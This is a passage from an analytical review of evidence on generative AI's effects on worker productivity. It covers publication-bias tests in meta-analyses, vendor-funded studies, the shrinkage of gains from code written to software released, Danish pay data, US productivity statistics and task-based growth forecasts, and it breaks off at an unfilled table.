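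Coupé and Wu's results are consistent with this explanation, although they compared experiments with quasi-experiments, not laboratories with workplaces. When they used correlations, which also depend on how uneven the work is, experiments showed a significantly stronger link between AI and productivity than quasi-experiments did. In percentages, the effect in experiments was about one percentage point smaller, but the standard error of that difference was 7 points, so a sizeable gap is still possible.

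Workplace studies also tend to include people who had access to AI but didn't use it, which dilutes the effect. The measures differ too, since laboratory studies timed tasks while most of the others counted commits. The laboratory figure is a poor guide to what a company will gain, but the near-zero figure for open-source projects doesn't show that AI is useless there.

Maier and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the pooled effect hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. This is hard to judge from their studies, because six of the estimates come from versions of GitHub Copilot built on GPT-3 and only one comes from the Claude models that METR's developers used in 2025.

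### Why two tests for missing studies can disagree

Egger's test found strong asymmetry in the programming studies (p < 0.001). Maier and colleagues then used trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing. As Hong and Reed describe it, the method removes the most extreme results on the crowded side of the funnel until the rest is symmetrical. It then puts them back and adds an invented mirror image of each one on the other side. It added no results to the programming studies.

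Both results can be correct because the methods detect different patterns. Egger's test checks whether effects grow as standard errors grow, while trim-and-fill checks whether extreme results on one side of the average lack a counterpart on the other. Suppose many large studies find effects of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and equally many small ones find 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The small studies have larger standard errors and larger effects, so Egger's test detects asymmetry. But if the average lies midway, at 0.35, every result above it has a counterpart the same distance below, so trim-and-fill detects no missing studies.

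The programming studies resemble this example, with large effects in small laboratory studies and smaller effects in large datasets from companies and open-source projects. Maier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect such real differences rather than missing results. Their formula for the standard error also adds a little asymmetry, because it includes the effect itself, so larger effects get larger standard errors. With 20 people in each group, the standard error is 0.32 when the effect is zero and 0.39 when the effect is 2.

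This explanation is plausible, but finding no missing studies with trim-and-fill is weak support for it, because the method may fail to detect missing studies when true effects vary this much. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) reports the same combination of results. Egger's test found asymmetry for two of three kinds of outcome, and trim-and-fill added no studies for any of them.

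A better check would be to look for asymmetry among laboratory studies alone, so that differences in setting couldn't explain it. Maier and colleagues had only seven such studies, and they followed guidance that recommends at least ten estimates. They also couldn't tell whether journals favour large effects, because all six peer-reviewed studies in their sample took place in laboratories, while every study of a company or open-source project was still a preprint when they collected the data.

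### Newer experiments

The largest recent collection is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. On 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 estimates from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (interval 0.45 to 0.61). This figure covers more than workers' productivity, since it includes students and combines speed, accuracy and creativity.

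In 54 experiments, the researchers also tested the AI on its own. People working with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Both findings can be true. If a person scores 50, the AI scores 80 and the two together score 70, the person does better with the AI than without it, but the AI would do better alone. The comparison with people alone is the relevant one for worker productivity, but an employer deciding whether a task needs a person at all would want the comparison with whichever does better alone.

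Vaccaro and colleagues found the same conflict between tests as in the programming studies. For the comparison with people alone, Egger's test showed that smaller experiments reported larger effects (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. They say these results don't settle the question. Their rule of accepting only peer-reviewed papers may even make publication bias worse. Of Maier and colleagues' 14 studies as they stood, it would have kept only the six done in laboratories.

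Participants recruited through crowdwork websites gained less from AI than other participants did, which goes against the suspicion that online experiments exaggerate AI's benefits. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory because the groups also differed in other ways.

The agents could also have made mistakes. OpenAI models selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and an Anthropic model rechecked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even with no errors found in 30 papers, the share of papers with extraction errors could be as high as about 10%. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, so a larger check by independent people would help.

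### Who runs and pays for the studies

A company that sells an AI tool gains from evidence that the tool works. Its researchers may choose tasks that suit the tool, emphasise the best outcome or not publish a disappointing study. For this reason, Farrag's (2026) review of research on AI coding tools, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, classes GitHub's own studies of Copilot as supplementary evidence.

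Neither Coupé and Wu nor Maier and colleagues recorded whether a study's authors worked for an AI vendor, so we can't tell from their data how much vendor employment matters. Some of the best-known studies allow a rough comparison. Farrag also reports a trial in which Google tested AI on its own engineers.

| | Some authors worked for the AI's vendor | No authors worked for the AI's vendor |
|---|---|---|
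| Set tasks | Copilot exercise: 56% less time | ChatGPT writing tasks: 40% less time |
| Real or realistic work | Cui and colleagues: 26% more pull requests; Google's trial: 21% faster; *Dear Diary*: no significant effect | Call-centre agents: 15% more issues per hour; METR's first trial: 19% more time |

Results are larger on set tasks than in more realistic work, whether or not a vendor took part. Vendors' researchers have also published results unfavourable to their products. *Dear Diary*, whose authors include Microsoft staff, is one of the two studies that Coupé and Wu classed as finding no significant effect. Dillon and colleagues, some of whom worked for Microsoft, reported that its assistant did not reduce time in meetings. These few studies suggest that the setting matters more than the researchers' employer, but they differ in tools, tasks and measures, so they can't rule out a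 vendor effect.

Published studies can't show what a company decided not to publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises a *WIRED* report about Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025. In his farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous sources told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects. OpenAI said it had only widened the research team's scope. The allegations concern harm to the economy in general, and nobody has shown that the company held back a productivity study.

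Funnel plots would be poor at detecting a vendor's decision to withhold a disappointing study. PET, PEESE and trim-and-fill assume that the missing studies are small and imprecise. But a vendor with millions of users can run a very precise study, and withholding it would leave a gap at the top of the funnel, where these methods assume that nothing is missing.

The usual defence of vendor involvement is that outside researchers need a company's permission to randomise thousands of employees' software licences or collect their activity records. Ignoring every study that involved a vendor would probably make the evidence worse, because readers would lose the experiments at Microsoft and Accenture and the one across 66 firms, and would rely more on small laboratory studies.

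The reply is a reason to involve the company, but not to let it control what gets published. Before the data exist, the company can agree to let outside authors publish whatever they find, and the team can register its main outcome. At least one outside author should be able to analyse the full records. A reader can look for these safeguards in the paper and give less weight to a vendor's study that lacks them, especially if the company could have run several studies and released only one.

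### The rewards for surprising results

Incentives can also favor negative results. After many reports that AI speeds up work, a study that finds the opposite attracts more attention than one that finds another modest gain. METR's trial, which found a slowdown, was small and imprecise, yet Farrag calls it the most rigorous in the literature and bases a theory partly on its contrast with earlier gains. Some businesses also profit from alarming results. Farrag cites two companies that sell tools for measuring programmers' work: GitClear, which projected that the amount of code programmers soon rewrite or remove would double, and Uplevel, which found more bugs in the code of developers who had Copilot.

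METR published the second trial even though the results no longer showed a slowdown, which is some evidence against a preference for bad news. Cunningham now works at METR, according to its staff profile *Tom Cunningham*. METR had published the slowdown before he left OpenAI, so his criticism of that company probably didn't influence the decision to publish it.

If researchers favour striking results in both directions, results from the middle of the funnel can be missing while it stays roughly symmetrical, so Egger's test may not detect the bias. When the true effect is near zero, the average stays about right, but the results appear to vary more than they really do. When the true effect is positive, most significant results are positive, so the average is still too high. Hong and Reed describe a model by Andrews and Kasy that allows for this kind of selection by estimating how much less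 likely a non-significant result is to be published, whatever its direction. Coupé and Wu didn't use it because the alternatives to PET and PEESE couldn't handle several estimates from the same study the way their three-level models do.

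## Do the gains reach finished products, pay and national statistics?

Employers and economists care about time saved on a task mainly because it could lead to more finished work, higher pay or faster economic growth. That depends on how workers use the time and whether colleagues and customers can use the extra output. Researchers have looked for these gains in surveys, software releases, payroll records and national accounts, and have mostly found much smaller effects than in the experiments.

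### Surveys of time saved

Using a quarterly online survey in the United States, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* that workers who used generative AI had saved 5.4% of their hours in the previous week. They calculated that this suggests a 1.1% rise in productivity for the whole workforce, which is lower mainly because people who don't use AI save no time.

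Survey respondents who used AI for their job in the past week estimate how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series on the St. Louis Fed's FRED site, reports these estimated savings as a share of all workers' hours. The share rose from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If the estimates were right and people used the saved time for equally valuable work, AI would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth over that year.

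As with other surveys of time saved, the answers are weak evidence because respondents have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Developers in METR's study misjudged that comparison by about 40 percentage points. Respondents may also count time saved on work that they would have skipped without AI.

Workers also report only their own time, so the survey may miss time colleagues spend correcting unchecked drafts. The upward trend is more informative than the level, since a constant exaggeration wouldn't produce a rise. But the rise could come from more people using AI, larger savings per user, or both.

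### From code to software that people use

Software is a good place to follow a gain from task to product, because developers' records show most of the steps in between. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used Copilot. They studied autocomplete, Copilot's original form, for 2022 and two kinds of agents for 2025. Supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a task alone.

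Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year, before the tool existed, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

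They also applied the method to developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Those developers' commits settled about 23% above the earlier level, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Busy periods might therefore explain some of the estimated effect of AI, but not most of it.

The gains shrink between writing code and publishing a release:

| Stage | Rise with autocomplete | Rise with supervised agents |
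|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

These figures describe the period 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The paper's headline result is that AI raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The 180% is the sum of the effects of autocomplete (36%), supervised agents (109%) and autonomous agents (34%). These effects come from partly different developers in different years, so no single group showed a rise of 180%. The 30% for releases leaves out autonomous agents, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate their contribution. It is fairer to compare it with the 145% rise in commits from autocomplete and supervised agents. If the two estimates behind the 30% are independent, their standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 21%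 to 40%.

The 109% is also an average of each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely writes code counts as much as someone who writes it all day. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. With supervised agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting each quarter by its earlier number of commits gives a rise of roughly 70% in total commits.

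The estimate for releases also comes from fewer people, because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of those in the analysis of supervised agents. These developers may be more active than the rest and so gain less at every stage. This could make the decline in the table look steeper than it is, although Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers with different levels of earlier activity.

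Released software is useful only if people install it. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, excluding those from the largest technology companies. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Google Play apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000, and the number of new Chrome extensions also grew. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores.

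Demirer and colleagues argue that users didn't gain from a better choice of apps either, because a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. In Apple's store, the share with at least ten ratings after three months fell from about 21% to 14%. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number reaching ten ratings still rose by about a third. More small groups of users may therefore have found an app that suited them.

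The store data also leave out improvements to existing apps, as well as software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses. They are good evidence that a large increase in new apps hasn't produced a similar rise in use, but they can't show how much AI has improved software as a whole.

### Why extra code may not become extra software

Before users can install a program, someone has to decide what to build, write the code, review it, test it and publish it. If AI speeds up only the writing, unfinished work piles up at the other steps. The slowest essential step then limits the output of the whole process, an idea economists call the weak-link hypothesis.

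Demirer and colleagues describe it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose the output of the previous stage grows by a factor *A* while people put in the same effort as before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

1 / ∛(0.75 / *A*³ + 0.25)

The 0.75 measures how strongly a stage responds to a small change in what it receives. The cubes come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With autocomplete, the number of changed lines was 3.28 times as high as before. The formula converts this to a 54% rise in files. Putting that rise back in, as 1.54, gives a 30% rise in commits. After three more steps, the model predicts 9% more releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured.

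Even if the amount of code grew without limit, the formula would give only about 9% more releases, because releases would still be limited by how fast people can review and publish code.

Demirer and colleagues chose the two values to match these results, so the close fit does not independently test the model, which they call highly stylised. The model also holds human effort fixed at each later stage, whereas real developers can spend the time they save on reviewing. With supervised agents, releases rose by 20%, about twice what the model predicts if AI only writes code. Demirer and colleagues suggest that newer tools also help with later stages, so the bottleneck may ease as AI takes over more of the process. Companies can also ease it by checking less, as the company He and colleagues studied did, but this may pass faults on to users.

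Weak demand is another possible bottleneck. People have limited time to find and try new apps, so downloads might stay flat even if the new apps were as good as the old ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell this apart from a fall in quality.

### What Anthropic's code figure measures

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. That figure measures the volume of code, the first stage in the table above, where AI's effects are largest. It doesn't measure how much Anthropic's products improved, how many the company finished or what the computing cost.

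The number also depends heavily on how Anthropic counts. Its earlier figure, for the second quarter of 2026, was eight times the level of 2021 to 2024. Unless the volume of code grew several-fold in a few months, the two figures must cover different code or different people.

The 45-fold rise in code is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers have changed how they work, but not that their productivity rose 45-fold. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. That estimate is about the result of the work, and the large gap between the two figures suggests that the amount of code is a poor measure of output.

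### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI makes workers more productive, they might earn more or work less. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for such changes in Denmark, where the national statistics office can link survey answers to monthly payroll records. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people to take the survey, and about 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces responded.

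Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. By December 2024, two years after the launch, the average effects on earnings, recorded hours and hourly wages were all close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied, or among people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits.

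They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Employment and total wages changed by about the same amount in both groups. Young workers in the most exposed occupations lost jobs in Denmark, as in the United States, but the losses were not concentrated in workplaces that had adopted AI.

These results rule out large changes in pay, but they don't rule out modest gains in productivity. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that users saved an average of 3% of their time. If employers had passed the whole gain on to workers, pay would have risen by about 3%, which the study would have detected. If they had passed on half, pay would have risen by about 1.5%, which is too small to rule out. (The earlier version claimed to rule out effects above 1%, so anyone who still quotes that figure is overstating the precision of the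 current estimates.)

Workers may also use the time they save without any change to their pay or contracted hours. In the survey, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that encouraged or provided chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% elsewhere. Some of these tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, are extra work that comes with adopting AI.

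Humlum and Vestergaard found one way pay might rise later. People who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But people often change jobs to earn more, so AI probably didn't cause all of that difference. Too few people switched to affect average earnings.

The study also can't show what happened to output. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether firms that used chatbots earned more revenue per hour. The payroll data end in 2024, before most workers could use agents.

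### What executives report

Executives can see a firm's sales and costs, which most workers can't. Research teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked nearly 6,000 senior managers the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of the businesses used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite this work as evidence that AI use is widespread but executives have seen limited effects on employment or productivity.

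A separate survey of American executives, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. Executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. But the gains they reported were larger than those the researchers could measure. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not lower costs.

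Fortune (2026) reported in May that researchers in the Federal Reserve system had measured productivity from indicators such as company revenue, and attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". Delay could explain it, because a firm may spend months developing a product before selling it. Executives may also be too optimistic about a technology they chose to buy, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish delay from optimism.

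Revenue is also an imperfect measure of productivity. If AI lets all translation agencies produce 10% more per hour, and competition then cuts their prices by about 10%, their revenue per hour hardly changes. The agencies are more productive, but their customers receive the benefit. National statisticians try to correct for this by adjusting output for price changes.

### American productivity figures

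Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). This means it rose about 0.9% during the quarter, a pace that would produce 3.6% growth if it lasted a whole year.

Quarterly figures are too unstable to reveal the effect of AI. US nonfarm productivity grew 3.6% in the third quarter, compared with 2.1% in the previous quarter and the 2.8% forecasters had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The forecast error of 0.8 points is larger than the effect of AI implied by workers' own reports, which is half a point a year.

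A full year is a better guide. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the long-run average of about 2% given in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*. AI may still have contributed, because growth might have been lower without it.

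Some economists see the first signs of a productivity boom. Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the call-centre study, wrote in early 2026 that the "AI productivity take-off is finally visible". Fortune (2026) reported in February that the government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output was the same, workers produced more on average than the earlier job figures implied. Imas, who had previously seen no effect in national figures, concluded in March 2026 that the revised data showed signs of gains from AI.

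However, output per hour can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Economist* notes that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in almost a third of years since 1950. Firms can also work their staff and machines harder when demand is high, which raises measured productivity without any new technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how hard firms work their staff and machines, or for changes in hours worked.

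The timing of the gains and the industries where they occurred are also evidence against a large effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the rise since late 2022. Productivity did grow faster in industries that used more AI, but AI adoption explained little of the national change.

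Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between the two sides. In November, he wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that a small productivity gain from AI was beginning to appear, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". In July, he had suggested that AI had contributed perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total to productivity growth since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news article. Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period.

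The same article quotes a more sceptical economist, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD. Mihov calculated that total factor productivity did not drive the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025. If that is right, workers produced more because they had more equipment or other capital. Mihov also found that total factor productivity was falling in 2026, but made that calculation before the strong third quarter.

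The boom in building data centres also raises GDP, but this gain comes from spending and would exist even if the data centres never helped anyone work faster, so it isn't evidence of higher productivity. Furman estimates that the building work has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when the related rise in share prices is included. The extra investment has reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that is imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP.

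### Three explanations for the gap

Experiments show larger gains than national figures partly because they measure only tasks that people do with AI, while national productivity covers all hours of work, most of which people do without AI. A 40% gain on tasks done with AI is therefore compatible with a saving of only 2.2% of all working hours, which is what workers report. The remaining gap to explain is between that 2.2% and the national gain, which Furman puts at about 0.5%. Both numbers are uncertain, and Furman's is one economist's judgement, not a measurement.

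One explanation is that the gains on tasks are overstated. Workers may exaggerate the time they save, and earlier sections described reasons to doubt the largest experimental results. But exaggeration can't account for all of the measured gains, because the call-centre agents' gain came from company records, and Demirer and colleagues found more releases as well as more code. Their results suggest that early measures, such as the amount of code written, overstate the gain in finished products, but they don't show that the gain is zero.

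The gains may instead be real but delayed, or absorbed by other work. Syverson, writing for EIG (2026), calls AI plausibly the newest general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the economy, as electricity and computers were. Firms may need years to reorganise around such a technology, and productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. If a firm's staff save 2% of their hours with AI but spend 2% learning to use it and checking its output, the firm's measured productivity stays the same until the learning ends.

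Furman says some firms have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI, most have hardly begun to use it, and perhaps 10% have gained a lot. If that 10% produced a tenth of national output and had become 10% more productive, they would raise the total by about 1%, and losses at the firms that became less productive would offset part of that. The evidence for absorption is fairly strong, because Danish workers describe moving saved time to other tasks and Demirer and colleagues observed the gains shrinking from stage to stage.

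Evidence that the full gains will arrive later is weaker. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, quoted by Fortune, compare the present with the mid-1990s, when the internet's effect on productivity was not yet clear in the data. A comparison with one successful technology can't show that AI will follow the same path. The J-curve also fits almost any disappointing figure unless its supporters say when the rise should begin. In February, the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in data on jobs, productivity or inflation, and wrote that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

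The remaining possibility is that official statistics miss the gains. RAND, an American research organisation, explains that free services such as chatbots are largely left out of GDP, and that statisticians may overstate inflation when products improve quickly. Overstating inflation makes real output and productivity look too low. And if a teacher uses AI to give pupils better feedback in the same hours, measured output per hour may not change.

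But poor measurement can explain a missing AI effect only if statistics miss more output now than they did before AI. The value people get from chatbots at home benefits them as consumers but doesn't count as a gain in workers' productivity. In software, where researchers can measure use without prices by counting downloads, use of new apps hasn't risen. Statistics could still be missing real improvements in education, health care and other services, but mismeasurement so far has the least direct evidence of the three explanations.

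On present evidence, much of the gap between reported gains and what shows up in finished products, pay and national statistics probably arises because other work absorbs the time saved and slow human steps hold up the results. Exaggerated reports explain some of the rest. All three explanations can be partly true, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

### Evidence that would separate them

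Researchers can test the explanations because they imply different outcomes for firms and workers. Better national data alone won't show which explanation is right, because too many other things affect productivity.

| Test | Gains are overstated | Gains are delayed or absorbed | Statistics miss the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare workers' reported savings with records of their tasks | Records show much smaller savings | Records confirm the savings, but finished output rises less | Records confirm the savings, and output or quality rises |
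| Follow early and late adopters for several years | Early adopters gain no lead | Early adopters pull ahead in output and revenue | Early adopters pull ahead in quality, but not in revenue |
| Speed up review, approval and other human steps | Finished output changes about as much as it would without AI | Finished output rises much more in teams with AI | Direct counts rise, but official measures don't |

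The most informative experiment would give AI to whole teams chosen at random and measure what they finish over a year or more, including quality and the cost of the tools. Most field experiments have randomised individuals, so a worker with AI often had to wait for colleagues without it. Researchers running the team experiment could also give half the teams extra help with reviewing. If finished output rose mainly in teams with both AI and the extra help, human bottlenecks would be the likely cause of the earlier shortfall.

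Company records could help sooner. Linking the Danish surveys to company accounts from 2023 onwards would show whether workplaces that adopted chatbots went on to earn more per hour. Researchers would still need to account for the selection effect, since successful firms may adopt AI faster. To detect missing output, they could add measures that don't depend on prices, such as cases resolved correctly, patients treated or customers' waiting times.

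Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) have proposed indicators for judging whether AI's effects on the national economy are still limited to investment or now extend to jobs and productivity. A convincing sign would be several years of faster growth in total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use staff and machines. The faster growth should start in industries that use AI heavily, spread to others and continue when spending on data centres slows.

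## What the uncertainty does to economic forecasts

Economists often forecast growth by multiplying the time AI saves on a task by an estimate of the share of the economy's work that consists of such tasks. Any error in the experimental estimates of time saved therefore carries over into the forecast, as does any error in the other numbers, some of which are much less certain.

### From one task to the whole economy

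A well-known example is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which forecasts AI's effect on American total factor productivity over ten years. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

gain = share of tasks affected × saving in labour cost on those tasks × labour's share of their cost

Acemoglu gets the first number by combining an estimate that AI could help with or take over about 20% of American work, measured by wages, with an assumption that using AI will be profitable for 23% of that work. This leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), not chatbots.

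The second number, 27%, is the average of the results from the ChatGPT writing experiment and the call-centre study. The third number is needed because AI saves only labour, and the cost of a task also includes equipment, buildings and software.

Of every $100 the economy produces, the affected tasks account for $4.60. If labour's share of their cost is 0.57, wages make up $2.62 of that, and saving 27% of the wages frees 71 cents. Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 0.71% over ten years. The published version of the paper adjusts for labour's share slightly differently and gives 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

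Economists justify this multiplication with a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1% fewer resources. Adding up these savings across all tasks gives the total gain, as long as the changes are small and markets work well.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He assumes that at most 73% of the affected tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. Multiplying by 0.80 (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) lowers the estimate to 0.53%. He calls these assumptions speculative.

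The paper's GDP forecasts are higher, between 0.93% and 1.56% over the decade, because firms would also invest more. The extra investment comes out of consumption, so it doesn't make people better off the way a productivity gain does. Some of the forecasts below also include extra investment, so they look somewhat larger next to Acemoglu's 0.66%.

### What the 0.57 and the 27% mean

Coupé and Wu mistakenly describe the 0.57 as the share of jobs exposed to generative AI. It is a labour share, which Acemoglu uses to turn a saving in labour cost into a saving in total cost. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use 0.57 in the same way and call it the labour share adjusted for exposure to AI. The mistake doesn't affect Coupé and Wu's pooled estimates, but a reader who accepted it would think Acemoglu expected AI to affect more than half of all jobs, when he forecasts that it will affect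 4.6% of tasks.

The 27% also mixes time saved with output per hour. The formula requires a fall in cost, which corresponds to time saved. Measuring both studies as time saved lowers the average to 26% and the ten-year gain from 0.71% to 0.68%, so the mix-up barely changes this forecast. Measuring both as output per hour, which is wrong for this formula, would raise the gain to about 1.1%.

### Rerunning the forecast with pooled estimates

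An average of two studies is a weak basis for a national forecast. Pooling 41 studies gives an estimate of about 17% with little correction for publication bias and 7.4% with a stronger one. If both figures are rises in output per hour, they equal time savings of 14.5% and 6.9%. In the table, labour's share stays at 0.57 and the share of tasks at 4.6%.

| Evidence | Time saved | Gain over ten years | Extra growth a year |
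|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's two studies | 27% | 0.71% | 0.07 points |
| Pooled studies, little correction | 14.5% | 0.38% | 0.04 points |
| Pooled studies, stronger correction | 6.9% | 0.18% | 0.02 points |

The conversion is rough because the pooled figures also include measures of quality and some savings already expressed as percentages of time. If the whole 17% were time saved, the ten-year gain would be 0.45% instead of 0.38%.

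Replacing the 27% with the lowest estimate cuts the forecast by three quarters, but that is only 0.05 percentage points a year. American productivity usually grows by about 2% a year, and forecasters recently misjudged a single quarter's annualised growth by 0.8 points. Economists therefore could not tell from national statistics which row of the table was right.

Acemoglu's forecast would stay low even with larger savings. If AI did all the affected tasks with no human labour, the formula would give 2.6% over ten years. The forecast is low mainly because it includes so few tasks.

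### Why the share of tasks matters more

Doubling any number in the formula doubles the forecast. The share of tasks is therefore the most important number, because it is the one we know least about.

In Aghion and Bunel's review, estimates of the share of work AI could affect run from 18.5% to 68%. The low figures come from studies that rated individual tasks, and the high ones from a study that rated the abilities each job needs. The share of that work where AI is worth its cost depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. It rises from 23% to about 50% within ten years if computing costs fall 22% a year, and to about 80% if they fall 50% a year. Multiplying the two shares gives 4% of tasks at the lowest values and 54% at the highest.

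The table shows the gain in total factor productivity over ten years for different combinations.

| Time saved | 4.6% of tasks | 10% of tasks | 30% of tasks | 54% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 14.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 27% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 12.4% |

The forecast grows about sixfold from the top row to the bottom and about twelvefold from the first column to the last. Better experiments would narrow the range of rows, but they can't show which column is right, because researchers choose tasks on which people might plausibly use AI.

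The two inputs also depend on each other. A tool that saves 40% of the time is worth buying for more tasks than one that saves 7%, so weaker evidence on savings should also lower the estimated share of tasks. The table holds that share fixed, so it understates how much the experimental results affect the forecast.

Surveys that estimate the share of all working hours saved by AI offer a rough check, because that share combines both inputs. Acemoglu's numbers imply a saving of about 1.2% of working time by the end of the decade (4.6% × 27%). In the American survey described earlier, workers reported saving 2.2% of all hours by early 2026. People are poor judges of the time they save, but even if only 60% of the reported saving is real, AI already saves more time than Acemoglu forecast for the 2030s.

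In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu says to watch for AI tools that can automate roughly 40% of a typical worker's tasks. With a 27% saving, automating that share would add about 6% to productivity over ten years.

### When savings are large

Hulten's theorem works well for small changes, but some newer forecasts assume that AI will save most of the time a task takes. The result then depends heavily on how easily firms can substitute tasks that have become cheaper for other tasks, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, firms need every task in fixed proportions, so extra legal drafting is no use without more time in court. At one, firms spend a constant share of their costs on each task. At two, they shift spending towards the tasks AI has made cheaper.

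Suppose labour on the affected tasks makes up a share *w* of all costs and AI saves a fraction *s* of it. The rise in productivity is then:

- elasticity 0: 1 / (1 − *ws*) − 1
- elasticity 1: (1 − *s*)^−*w* − 1
- elasticity 2: *ws* / (1 − *s*)

| Assumption about AI | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
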